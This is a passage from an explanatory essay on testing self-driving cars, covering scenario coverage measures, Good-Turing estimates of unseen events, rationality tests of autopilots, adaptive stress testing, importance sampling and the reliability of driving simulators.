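Testers can separate the decision from luck by asking what information was available to the car and what else might have happened. For the parked van, they can repeat the scene with a child in the worst position and check whether the car's speed still leaves room to stop. A rule such as the RSS safe distance works similarly, because a car violates it as soon as the gap becomes too small, even if the car in front never brakes. In both cases, testers have to decide which possibilities a good driver should allow for, which again depends on what is reasonably foreseeable.

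In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses argue that results alone cannot show whether an autonomous system decides well. They divide a decision into perceiving the situation, reasoning about it and selecting an action. An error at any stage can lead to a wrong action, and each stage calls for a different repair. Testers therefore need to see how the system represents the world and compare that with the real situation.

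One example from Sparrow and colleagues is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The investigation was still open when they wrote, so they could only list possible causes. The car might have misclassified her as something harmless, predicted her path wrongly, or detected the danger and left the response to the human safety driver.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between labels such as vehicle and bicycle, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements, which it needed to predict her path. When it recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for a second because Uber wanted to avoid reacting to false alarms. Engineers could not have learned which of these problems to fix from a test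 report that recorded only a collision. The same decisions might not have led to a crash if she had walked a little faster.

David Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, gives another reason to look inside the system. He argues that testers should care why it behaved correctly, since a sound reason is likely to hold in untested situations. A car that slows near a school because it has recognised children will probably slow near a playground too, but one that slows because of a particular fence may not.

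The reasons for a network's decisions can be hard to judge even when researchers can find them. Tate cites an analysis of PilotNet, an experimental steering network from the chip company NVIDIA. The network almost ignored the road surface and relied on features that showed where the road ended. That seems a sensible way to stay on a road, but a successful drive doesn't show how the network would steer where those features were missing.

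### What goes back to physics

Two of these methods, the RSS formula and the model driver in Regulation 157, turn a judgement about driving into a calculation based on speeds, distances and braking. Once regulators fix the assumptions, anyone with accurate measurements can check the verdict. The results also vary regularly with the inputs. For example, the safe gap grows steadily with the rear car's speed and response time, so engineers can find its worst case at a combination of extreme input values, as they can for a brake.

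A regular rule for judging a learned function doesn't make the function itself regular. A car may keep a safe distance behind a black van and a white van but fail to detect a silver one. A tester can use the formula to establish that the third gap was too small, but not to predict that it would be. Instruments can measure the true distance on a test track, but on the road the car has to rely on its own perception, for which nobody has a specification.

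Calculations of this kind also leave out much of what people mean by good driving. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises scenario tests for concentrating on collisions. A car that stays parked would pass many such tests. A Waymo car that passes a school bus with its stop arm out may hit nobody and keep a safe distance from everyone, but it has clearly done the wrong thing.

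The law supplies a clear answer in the school-bus case, but not when a car has to join a dense line of traffic. If the car waits for a generous gap, it may hold up everyone behind it, and if it pushes in, another driver may have to brake. RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes these ideas as fundamentally social, since they depend on what a particular society accepts. Engineers therefore can't determine how much braking is acceptable just by measuring how hard the other driver had to brake.

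## What does it mean to have covered the scenarios?

Once testers can judge a single result, they have to decide which situations to test the car in and when they have tested enough of them. They often report progress as the percentage of scenarios covered, but that percentage is based on a list someone wrote before the tests began, so a team can cover the whole list and still miss a situation that later leads to a death.

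### From a sentence to a test

PEGASUS, a German research project of the late 2010s, brought together carmakers, suppliers and researchers to work out how to test automated driving on motorways. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018), which acknowledges discussions with project members, names three levels of detail at which testers describe a scenario: functional (in words), logical (with a range for each parameter) and concrete (with every value fixed).

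A cut-in shows the steps. The functional scenario is one sentence: on a motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the space ahead of the automated car. The other two levels might look like this:

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car's speed | 80 to 120 km/h | 108 km/h |
| Gap between the cars | 0 to 90 m | 30 m |
| Rate at which the gap changes | −20 to +10 m/s | −10 m/s |
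| Other car's sideways speed | 0.5 to 2 m/s | 1 m/s |

*Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) gives the ranges for the gap and its rate of change, presumably in metres and metres per second, and bases them on recorded driving. The other two ranges are illustrative. In the concrete scenario, the cars would meet after three seconds if neither changed speed. To make this a test case, testers add a pass/fail criterion, such as no collision (*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, 2020).

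If testers picked gaps and rates at random from these ranges, only about half of their runs could separate a good car from a bad one. In a third of the runs the gap is growing, so the automated car can pass the test without doing anything. In about another 14%, a car that takes a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² would still collide.

Engineers also need a reason to stop at 90 metres or 20 metres per second. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* sets the ranges so that a car will meet a case outside them no more often than a chosen rate:

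chosen rate = (cut-ins per hour) × (share of cut-ins outside the ranges)

If a car meets five cut-ins an hour and the chosen rate allows one to fall outside the test ranges every 10,000 hours, then only one cut-in in 50,000 may fall outside them. HighD, a large set of drone recordings from German motorways, contains 2,992 cut-ins, so engineers using it would have to extrapolate well beyond the recorded data. The method does this either by smoothing the recorded values into a continuous distribution or by fitting a curve to the most extreme ones. Either way, the limits of the test ranges depend on a statistical assumption about cases that nobody recorded.

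Testing a wide range of values doesn't help if engineers chose the wrong parameters. UN Regulation 157 describes a cut-in by both cars' initial speeds and the sideways speed of the car cutting in, and treats that car's forward speed as constant. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* took 362 recorded cut-ins, gave each one ten different starting gaps, and ran four driver models through the resulting 3,620 cases. It then repeated the runs with simplified versions of the cut-ins. Adding the average acceleration of the car cutting in generally brought the results closer to those from the recorded motion. Treating the lane change as instantaneous usually produced many false alarms, because the driver model had less time to react.

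When a vehicle ahead braked, many failures that occurred with the recorded motion did not occur with the regulation's simplified version. A tester could cover every value of the regulation's parameters without seeing those failures. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) similarly distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix a few attributes from those that fix every vehicle's whole path.

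The list of functional scenarios needs a justification too. Under ISO 34502, an international standard based on work by Japanese carmakers, engineers derive critical scenarios from the top down. According to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), they combine risk factors from perception, planning and control, the three stages of a typical automated driving system. On a motorway, the planning risks come from vehicles that cut in, cut out, approach too fast from behind or drive too slowly ahead. A cut-out is dangerous when it reveals a slower vehicle ahead.

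The scheme has few enough categories that reviewers can check whether each one has been tested. But it assumes that all vehicles behave reasonably, and it leaves out reversing and U-turns. Engineers could therefore test every category thoroughly and still not cover a driver who turns round on a motorway after missing an exit.

### Twenty parameters with five values each

A realistic scenario has more than four parameters. With only five values each, 20 parameters give 5²⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁴, which is far too many to run.

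Testers can reduce the number enormously by requiring only that every pair of values appears together in at least one test. This is called pairwise coverage. Three parameters with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests contain every pair:

| Test | Light | Road | Person crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | walking |
| 2 | day | wet | cycling |
| 3 | night | dry | cycling |
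| 4 | night | wet | walking |

The saving grows with the number of parameters. Twenty parameters form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for 4,750 in all. Each test covers 190 of these combinations, so a program that chooses the tests well can cover all 4,750 in a few dozen tests.

None of the four tests in the table includes a cyclist on a wet road at night. If the car fails only when all three conditions occur together, the tests miss the fault despite 100% pairwise coverage. With 20 parameters, there are 142,500 combinations of three values. Fifty tests can cover at most 57,000 of them, so at least 60% go untested. If a fault requires four particular values, fifty tests chosen at random would have about an 8% chance of triggering it.

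Pairwise testing has a good record in ordinary software. In the early 2000s, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied failure reports from several kinds of program. One or two conditions were enough to trigger most of the failures, and none needed more than six. This is partly because programmers usually write rules about a few variables at a time. A trained network combines all its inputs at once, so engineers can't assume its failures will depend on so few conditions.

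Menzel and colleagues describe combinatorial selection as systematic but say that it lacks a way to determine meaningful coverage. Pairwise coverage helps testers vary a small set of tests, and they can explore any suspicious pair in more detail, but it doesn't estimate how often the car will fail.

### The unknown and unsafe

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for functions that work as designed but not well enough, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely:

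| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car has handled the scenario well in tests | Engineers know that the car can cause harm here |
| Unknown | Nobody has thought of the scenario, but the car would cope | Nobody has thought of the scenario, and the car could cause harm |

Developers are supposed to shrink both the known and unknown unsafe areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can shrink the known area by improving the function or restricting where the car may drive. To shrink the unknown area, they first have to find the scenarios in it. A pedestrian with reflective strips at the joints was probably an unknown unsafe scenario for the Honda and the Mazda until the IIHS researchers tested it. The tests made the scenario known, and a successful repair would also make it safe.

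Retraining a network can make a scenario unsafe again after it has passed, so progress is not necessarily as steady as the picture suggests. Engineers also have to define the size of the unknown area by how often the car will meet the scenarios in it and how much harm they could do, because they can't measure it by counting those scenarios.

*Perspectives on Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* recommends random test generation for finding unanticipated problems. A generator can produce combinations that no engineer would have written down, but it can only combine elements that somebody has put into it. If nobody has included fallen pedestrians, none of its tests will contain one.

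### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians have a way to estimate the chance of meeting something new without knowing what it will be. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking. If N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and N is the total number of observations, then

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

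Suppose a fleet records 20,000 unusual events on the road and analysts sort them into 400 kinds, 150 of which occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next event will be of a new kind is 150/20,000, or 0.75%. If the fleet records 500 unusual events a day, about four of tomorrow's should fall outside the 400 kinds.

If we remove one event from the record, its kind will be missing from the other 19,999 only if that event was the sole example, which is true of 150 of the 20,000 events. The next real event is in much the same position as the one removed, so the chance that its kind is missing from the record is about 150 in 20,000.

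The Good-Turing estimate can distinguish between two fleets that seem equally safe. Suppose both encounter a surprise once every 10,000 km on average. Fleet A faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in a million km, while Fleet B faces 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million km. After 10 million km, each fleet has recorded about 1,000 surprises. Fleet A has recorded each kind about ten times, so almost no kind has occurred just once and its estimate is close to zero. Fleet B has recorded about 905 kinds exactly once, so its estimate is about 90%.

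If engineers perfectly repaired every fault they had seen, Fleet A would have almost no surprises left, but Fleet B would still have about 90% as many as before. Philip Koopman has warned that driving may resemble Fleet B, with a long tail of rare events that together are common. In that case, repairing faults one by one would improve safety very slowly.

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that events are independent and that future events come from the same mix as past ones. Neither is quite true of driving. Fifty cars that pass the same overturned lorry produce fifty records of one event, which makes a rare kind of event look common and the estimate too low. A fleet that moves from Phoenix to a city with snow faces a different mix, so its old records can't be used to predict how often it will meet new kinds of events.

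The result also depends on how analysts sort the events. Few kinds of event will appear only once if a mattress, a deer and a loose wheel all count as "object on road", but nearly every event will be new if analysts record each object's exact shape. A useful category groups events that the car handles in the same way, and engineers often don't know which events those are for a learned function. They might have put a pedestrian in black and a pedestrian in reflective strips in the same category, even though the car may respond to them differently. The estimate also leaves out events that the car failed to notice, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

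### Full coverage on a German motorway

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) measured how well a scenario list describes real traffic. It used the HighD recordings, which cover more than 40,000 km of driving at six places. The study treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as if it were the automated car, searched its surroundings for ten categories of scenario, such as a cut-in or a braking vehicle ahead, and found more than 200,000 scenarios.

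They then asked whether each category had occurred in varied circumstances. They used 18 tags, such as a truck nearby or a vehicle alongside in the left lane, which makes 180 combinations of category and tag. Each combination counts as fully covered once it has at least n examples:

coverage = (sum over all combinations of examples found, counting no more than n for each) / (180 × n)

With n set to 10, coverage was 100%. The published counts give about 96.6% for n = 100, because nine combinations have fewer than 100 examples. In eight of those, the automated car is changing lanes while another vehicle is alongside or also changing lanes. The rarest combination has 12 examples, while a vehicle cruising ahead accounts for 102,308 scenarios. The overall percentage doesn't show that the data are thinnest for some of the manoeuvres in which vehicles come closest.

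De Gelder and colleagues also found that about 75% of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario. In the remaining quarter, either no other vehicle was around or none was doing anything on the list. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the one under test), raised coverage to 100% without any new drone recordings. They point out that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also give 100%.

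Such results are possible because of the measures they chose. They follow a proposal by Rob Alexander and colleagues at the University of York that a coverage measure should give a percentage and that testers should be able to reach 100% in practice. This rules out kilometres driven, which have no upper limit, and failures found, because nobody knows how many there are. A measure that meets both conditions needs a finite list of things to cover. The world has no such list, so engineers have to write one, and the percentage can only describe how much of that list they have covered.

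*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of the research, found that studies that group similar scenarios can claim coverage only if the features they group by are complete. Studies that reconstruct scenarios from existing data, such as accident reports, did not explicitly discuss coverage.

De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness, which means that the data are missing no relevant detail. If a recording leaves out a motorcycle, every moment in it can still belong to a listed scenario even though the most important vehicle is absent. They also distinguish a car's ODD from its target operational domain, the conditions it actually meets, and leave measuring the gap between the two to future research. For example, SMIRK's ODD has at most one pedestrian, but a real country road may have two. Tests could cover the entire ODD without showing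 what SMIRK does when a second pedestrian appears.

A high score on a list of scenarios is still useful because it shows that engineers did not overlook what they already knew about, and a low score shows them where to collect more data. Developers also need to estimate whether their tests are missing any types of scenario, and Florian Hauer and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2019.

### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

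Even with a complete list of categories, testers run only one or a few examples from each and assume that the result applies to the rest. The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis has argued that this assumption needs support. Sifakis and Harel (2022) point out in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that established coverage criteria for hardware and software depend on a model of the system under test, and that autonomous systems would need far more powerful models.

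Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) extend the argument with experiments in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They begin with tests that reveal little. Suppose an automated car and another car approach a merge at the same speed, and they can collide only within five metres of the merge point. If their distances from that point differ by more than ten metres, they will miss each other even if the automated car ignores the other completely. A pass would then be due to luck and would not show that the automated car can merge safely.

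Tests can also be impossible to pass. In one set of 192 simulated accidents that Li and colleagues cite, the scripted vehicles were at fault in 151. In another set, 52 accidents were variations on four distinct situations, with irrelevant objects changed. Many tests or failures can therefore represent very few situations.

Li and colleagues' main experiments tested whether success in a hard case implies success in easier ones, a property they call rationality. An automated car had to merge or cross ahead of a car with priority, while a stationary vehicle stood on the far side. They calculated the shortest distances to the other two vehicles at which the automated car could still cross safely, given its acceleration and braking. They then ran tests around those distances and moved the other vehicles further away, which should never turn a pass into a failure.

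They tested eight openly available autopilots in simulation. Four had separate modules for tasks such as perception and planning, and the other four were end-to-end AI systems. Five of the eight were not rational, including all four end-to-end systems. In some scenario types, these four failed unsafely in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases after succeeding in a harder case. Apollo, the only irrational modular system, failed this way in 3.9% of lane-change tests and waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of tests at merges with a yield sign.

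Irrelevant changes sometimes also changed the result. LMDrive, one of the end-to-end systems, merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When Li and colleagues added a second car behind the first, LMDrive waited for both.

A brake engineer who tests only the worst case relies on rationality. If a driving function lacks rationality, passing the worst case doesn't show that the function would pass the others. Even a rational function can drive badly. Autoware met the rationality standard in these experiments, but it failed to make progress in the lane-change tests from all four starting conditions.

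Li and colleagues also tested what they call determinacy. If a car brakes safely from 30 metres per second, it passes through 27.5 on the way down. A new test that starts at 27.5 should proceed the same way from that point. All eight autopilots failed this requirement for acceleration, and seven failed it for braking. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 than when it had slowed to that speed from 30.

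A delay before braking may explain that difference. At 27.5 metres per second, a car covers 26 metres in just under a second. A car starting a new test has to detect the obstacle and apply its brakes, which a car that is already braking has done. Li and colleagues describe the car's state in this test by position and speed alone, so they would count such a delay as a lack of determinacy. If delay were the whole explanation, the stop from 30 metres per second would still be longer, and the worst-case test would remain valid.

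Their acceleration example is harder to dismiss. The Carla simulator's own autopilot crossed an intersection safely after starting at 5 metres per second. When the team restarted it at 6.3 metres per second, from a state it had passed through on that run, it accelerated more slowly and hit the other car. Whatever the cause, a tester would have been wrong to mark that intermediate state as covered by the first run.

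Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't obtain the guarantees driving needs unless they design autopilots to be rational and determinate. Their experiments support a narrower claim. They tested open systems in simple conflicts with one car that had priority, so the results don't show how often commercial cars behave this way. Failure rates estimated from random samples remain valid even if an autopilot isn't rational, but the lack of rationality undermines the common practice of testing a few extreme cases and treating the milder ones as covered.

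Tate's advice to ask why a system behaved correctly suggests a remedy. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study of military systems for the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends modelling what drives the system's decisions and checking that model before using it to choose tests. If engineers knew that a car's decision to merge depended only on distances and speeds, they could vary those and ignore the other car's colour. But Li and colleagues find it hard to imagine how developers could guarantee the rationality of an end-to-end network by design.

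## Can simulation stand in for the road?

If an autopilot can pass a hard test and then fail an easier one, engineers need far more tests than they could run on a track. Sifakis and Harel argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to assess an autonomous system as a whole. Engineers use simulators both to find failures and to estimate how often failures would happen on the road. The estimates depend much more on the accuracy of the simulator and the traffic in it, because a team can try to reproduce a simulated crash on a track but can't check a rate of two crashes per million trips that way.

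### Searching for the likeliest crash

Random simulations of ordinary traffic produce few crashes, so adaptive stress testing uses a search to find them. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a search for the most likely path to a failure and applies it to a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at about 40 km/h on an otherwise empty street.

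A hand-written program drives the car, and the search controls the disturbances. At each time step, the search sets each pedestrian's acceleration and the size of the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed. The simulator then advances one step and returns how unusual the disturbance was and whether the car has hit anyone. The search turns these results into a score and, over many runs, learns which sequences of disturbances score best.

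Each step before a collision has a cost:

cost of a step = log(1 + M)

M measures how far the disturbance is from the expected value under a model of pedestrians and sensors. For a single quantity, it is the number of standard deviations from the average. The penalty is zero if the pedestrian walks straight on and the car measures them perfectly, 0.69 for a disturbance of one standard deviation, and 1.39 for one of three. A run that ends without a collision receives a penalty of 10,000, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. This large penalty directs the search towards near misses and then collisions, and the small penalties direct it towards the least unusual collision.

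Koren and colleagues compared a search that builds a branching record of the sequences it has tried with one that trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. With two pedestrians, the branching search needed about 1.6 billion simulator steps, while the network needed one million and found a more probable crash. They report that the network always needed less than 1% of the branching search's steps, but in their results for one of the three scenes it needed 43%.

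In that scene, the car hit a pedestrian who walked into the road at an almost steady pace, for a total cost of only 1.7. The car's program ignored anyone who had not yet left the kerb, which the designers could fix. In the other two scenes, the pedestrian turned towards the car. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for those crashes and say they don't help a designer improve the car. They suggest searching only for collisions the car is responsible for, which would require a formal definition of responsibility such as RSS.

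Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the original method tends to return unavoidable crashes and repeat the same types. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of failures. Lee also describes a version that looks for cases where one system fails and another does not. Developers could use it to look for negative flips after an update.

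The crash that the search finds is the most likely one only according to the model of disturbances. Koren and colleagues assumed that pedestrians on average hold their course whatever the car does, and they acknowledge that real pedestrians may respond to the car or fail to notice it. A different assumption could lead the search to a different crash. If the search finds no crash, it may have missed the scenarios that lead to one. Testers also cannot estimate a failure rate from the number of crashes found, because the search is designed to cause crashes.

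### Making crashes common and counting each one for less

Importance sampling is a way to estimate a natural crash rate from crashes that testers have provoked. They draw their cases from a riskier distribution, q, instead of the natural one, P, and weight each crash by the ratio of the two probabilities:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) · Σ I(x) · P(x)/q(x)

The sum runs over the n simulated cases, and I(x) is 1 if case x ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

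Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes very hard on one trip in 10,000, and an automated car crashes on 2% of those trips and on no others. The true rate is two crashes per million trips, so a team simulating natural traffic would need about five million trips to see ten crashes. If the team instead makes the vehicle ahead brake hard in half of its runs, it will see about ten crashes in 1,000 runs. Each crash is then weighted by the real frequency of hard braking divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Multiplying ten crashes by 0.0002 and dividing by 1,000 runs gives the same rate of two per million, with one five-thousandth as many runs.

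The weights can't correct a wrong P. If drivers actually brake that hard on three trips in 10,000, the true rate is six per million, but the team will still report two per million, no matter how many runs it adds. The estimate also leaves out any kind of crash that the riskier traffic never produces.

Long runs cause another problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. A 13-second drive with a decision every tenth of a second has 130 steps. If the riskier traffic makes the ordinary choice 5% less likely at each step, a run made up entirely of ordinary choices has a weight of almost 800. A few runs with large weights can then dominate the estimate.

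*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a test in which the vehicles around the car under test behave naturally nearly all the time. At selected moments, the vehicle best placed to cause a crash may make a dangerous manoeuvre, with a probability set by a trained network. The team trained the network only on moments when a crash was a near possibility, which in a basic motorway test meant discarding 99.78% of the time steps. They called the method dense reinforcement learning because the remaining data are dense with useful information.

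In simulated natural traffic on a two-lane motorway, the test car crashed about 1.6 times in every ten million drives of 400 metres. Estimating that rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 190 million drives, in which about 30 crashes occur. In the trained traffic, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often, and the same precision took an average of 91,000 drives, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The weighted crash rates, both overall and for each type of crash, matched those from natural traffic within the precision of the tests. The reduction was about 940-fold for trips of 25 km and 2,400-fold at a simulated German roundabout.

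Feng and colleagues then tested a real car in virtual traffic on two test tracks in Michigan. They reached the same precision after about 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each. Their largest claimed speed-up, about 100,000-fold, comes from this comparison.

The car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so these tests examined how it planned and moved but not whether its sensors could detect another vehicle. The team also used a simplified traffic model on the tracks, so the crash rates don't predict how often the car would crash on Michigan's roads. The speed-up doesn't include the computation used to train the traffic on a cluster with 500 processor cores. Developers may be able to reuse the trained traffic for several versions of a car, since it also worked for a second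 driving model, with about a thousandth of the usual number of tests.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal those from the modelled natural traffic. They built that model from recordings of drivers made by the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, so it may not describe traffic elsewhere. It also assumes that a driver's next move depends only on the current positions and speeds. If such a model gives a driver a 10% chance of failing to brake at each tenth of a second, the chance of ten failures in a row is one in ten billion. But a real driver who looks at a phone for one second fails to brake ten times in a row. Importance sampling reduces the number of tests needed, but it would reproduce this error.

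Even with the right P, a badly trained network can underestimate the crash rate. This happened when Feng and colleagues let the network collect its own training data. If it didn't try a dangerous manoeuvre, it never learned that the manoeuvre caused crashes.

In 2023 Xintao Yan and colleagues from the same group addressed the traffic model by training a network to imitate traffic at a busy roundabout. They checked its ordinary driving, near misses and crashes against real statistics. Crashes are the most important events to check, but they are rare in any recording, so the real figures for them are the least certain.

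### The same test with a different verdict

Simulations are supposed to be repeatable, but a widely used simulator can pass a car in one run and fail it in the next. Testers call such a test flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran each test ten times in two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. They used 1,000 tests for most combinations of simulator and driving system, and 100 for the slowest. Most combinations had four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping clear of other vehicles. The table gives the share of flaky tests for whichever requirement had the most:

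| Simulator | Driving system | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in autopilot | 16% |
| CARLA | Pylot, a modular system | 6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser, an end-to-end network | 40% |
| BeamNG | Built-in autopilot | 74% |
| BeamNG | Built-in autopilot, lane keeping on an empty road | 1% |

In one CARLA test, the car narrowly avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in another. In one run of a different test, it left the road, crossed a car park and crashed into a building.

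Testers can't simply discard such runs as glitches, because they may point to real faults. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 tests with varying results and found only one that broke the laws of physics, when the streets disappeared from under the car. The others showed unstable control or small differences in driving. In BeamNG, running each test once revealed 240 lane-keeping failures, while running it ten times and counting any failure revealed 669. More runs are bound to find more failures, but a team that relies on a single run can miss many of them.

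Researchers have sometimes removed flaky tests from their datasets. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that between 1% and 5% of its tests were flaky and excludes them. If a car fails a test only occasionally because it has little margin, this practice removes some of the most informative cases.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in the CARLA simulator, but none were in MetaDrive. Driving simulators are therefore not inevitably flaky. However, *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) reports that flakiness is still common and lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running at the same time as possible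 causes.

CARLA's results vary between runs partly because of how the computer schedules its work. Nobody has shown that this variation matches the variation on real roads, so it doesn't necessarily make the simulator more realistic. A team that estimates a crash rate in such a simulator measures the car's failures and the simulator's irregularities together. This variation also interferes with adaptive stress testing, which returns to an earlier moment by replaying the same disturbances. If the replay unfolds differently, the search no longer continues along the path it had found.

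Testers may not know which scene they have tested. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that the CARLA simulator does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it placed. A team could therefore record a crowded street as tested when the simulated street was half empty.

### Disagreement between simulators and with real vehicles

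Even a perfectly repeatable simulator can be wrong. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Abdessalem and colleagues (2021) ran the same tests of a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A search found dangerous scenarios in both, but the same scenario could produce different safety violations and different movements of the car and pedestrian. The researchers recommend using several simulators. SMIRK, a project Borg also led, ran only in Pro-SiVIC, so its good results with children might not hold in PreScan, let alone on a street.

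*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) explores looking for failures on which simulators agree. In earlier work, requiring two simulators to agree predicted failures better than using either alone, but those failures were in a third simulator, modelled on a particular vehicle. Requiring agreement makes it less likely that a failure is a quirk of one program. But it also discards any real failure that only one simulator reproduces, and if both simulators draw reflective clothing badly, they could agree that an unsafe car is safe.

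In 2022 Andrea Stocco and colleagues compared a small physical car with its digital twin, a simulated copy. Some results carried over, and the team identified conditions in which physical testing added little. In other conditions, the two cars behaved differently even though the copy was made with care. The vehicle was a scale model driven by lane-keeping networks, so the study can't show how large the gap is for a commercial car. *SensoDat* (2024) notes similar differences between simulated and real drones.

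Vehicle dynamics are the easiest part of a driving simulator to validate because engineers can check simulated stopping distances against measured ones, much as they check a simulated wing.

A camera image has no single number like stopping distance to compare. Engineers can measure the average difference between a real image and a simulated one, but a network may still respond differently to the two even when that difference is small, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up. To reproduce the Mazda's failure to brake for reflective strips, a simulator might have had to model how the strips reflect the headlights and how the camera handles the glare. Because the cause was unknown, a programmer could not have told which details mattered.

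Engineers can also run a network on matching real and simulated scenes and compare its outputs. This is a better test than comparing pixels, but the result applies only to that network. After retraining, the network may be affected by a flaw in the simulated images that made no difference before, so engineers have to validate the sensor model again.

Other road users are hard to model because they react to the car. A recording shows what the driver behind did when the car braked, but not what that driver would have done if the car had braked a second earlier. Traffic models can simulate these reactions, although many were built for other purposes. Feng and colleagues had to replace the default drivers in SUMO, a popular traffic simulator, because those drivers were designed never to cause a crash.

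### Testing one learned model with another

Developers increasingly train simulators on recorded driving instead of programming them. A learned world simulator takes a scene and the car's next action and generates what the sensors would record a moment later. Repeating this step lets a driving system steer through the generated scene. In 2025 Wayve, a British self-driving company, introduced GAIA-2, which generates matching video for several cameras and lets engineers set the weather and the positions of other vehicles. In February 2026 Waymo presented a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. Waymo's simulator produces laser-scanner data as well as video, and the company showed it simulating events its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado.

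Learned simulators can produce much more lifelike images than hand-built ones, but they lack separate parts that engineers can check one at a time. An engineer can look up the friction of a wet road in a hand-built simulator and correct it, but in a learned one that friction is implicit in millions or billions of parameters, and further training to correct it may change something else.

The simulator and the driving system may also have the same gap in their training data. If a company trains both on recordings that contain hardly any people in reflective strips, the simulator may draw such a person as an ordinary pedestrian, and the driving system will brake. The system then passes the test because the simulator has left out what makes the person hard to recognise. An adversarial search can produce a false failure instead, by finding a scene in which the simulator makes a cyclist vanish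 and reappear in front of the car. Engineers would have to recognise this as the simulator's error to avoid trying to fix the car.

Importance sampling is difficult too, because it requires P(x), the probability of each case on the road. A learned simulator may generate scenes about as often as they appear in its training data, but companies often select those data to include more unusual events. Even if a developer could calculate how likely the simulator was to generate a scene, they still wouldn't know how often a car would meet it.

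Engineers can test a learned simulator by recreating real drives that were not in its training data, but what counts as a good result depends on how they will use the simulator. Suppose a driving system fails in 20 of 1,000 real scenes and in 20 of the 1,000 recreated ones, with only five failures occurring in the same scenes. The failure rates match, but the simulator missed 15 of the 20 real failures and produced 15 false alarms. It might be useful for estimating a failure rate in similar conditions, but it would be a poor guide to what needs repair. Engineers have few or no real drives through tornadoes to recreate, so they can't make this comparison for tornadoes.

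## How much failure-free operation is enough?

Engineers who can't trust a simulator's crash rate can count crashes on real roads instead. But serious crashes are rare, so a car can drive a long way without one and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same chance p of failing on every mile, and what happens on one mile doesn't affect any other. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, engineers need enough miles that a car that bad would get through them without a failure only 5% of the time:

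(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

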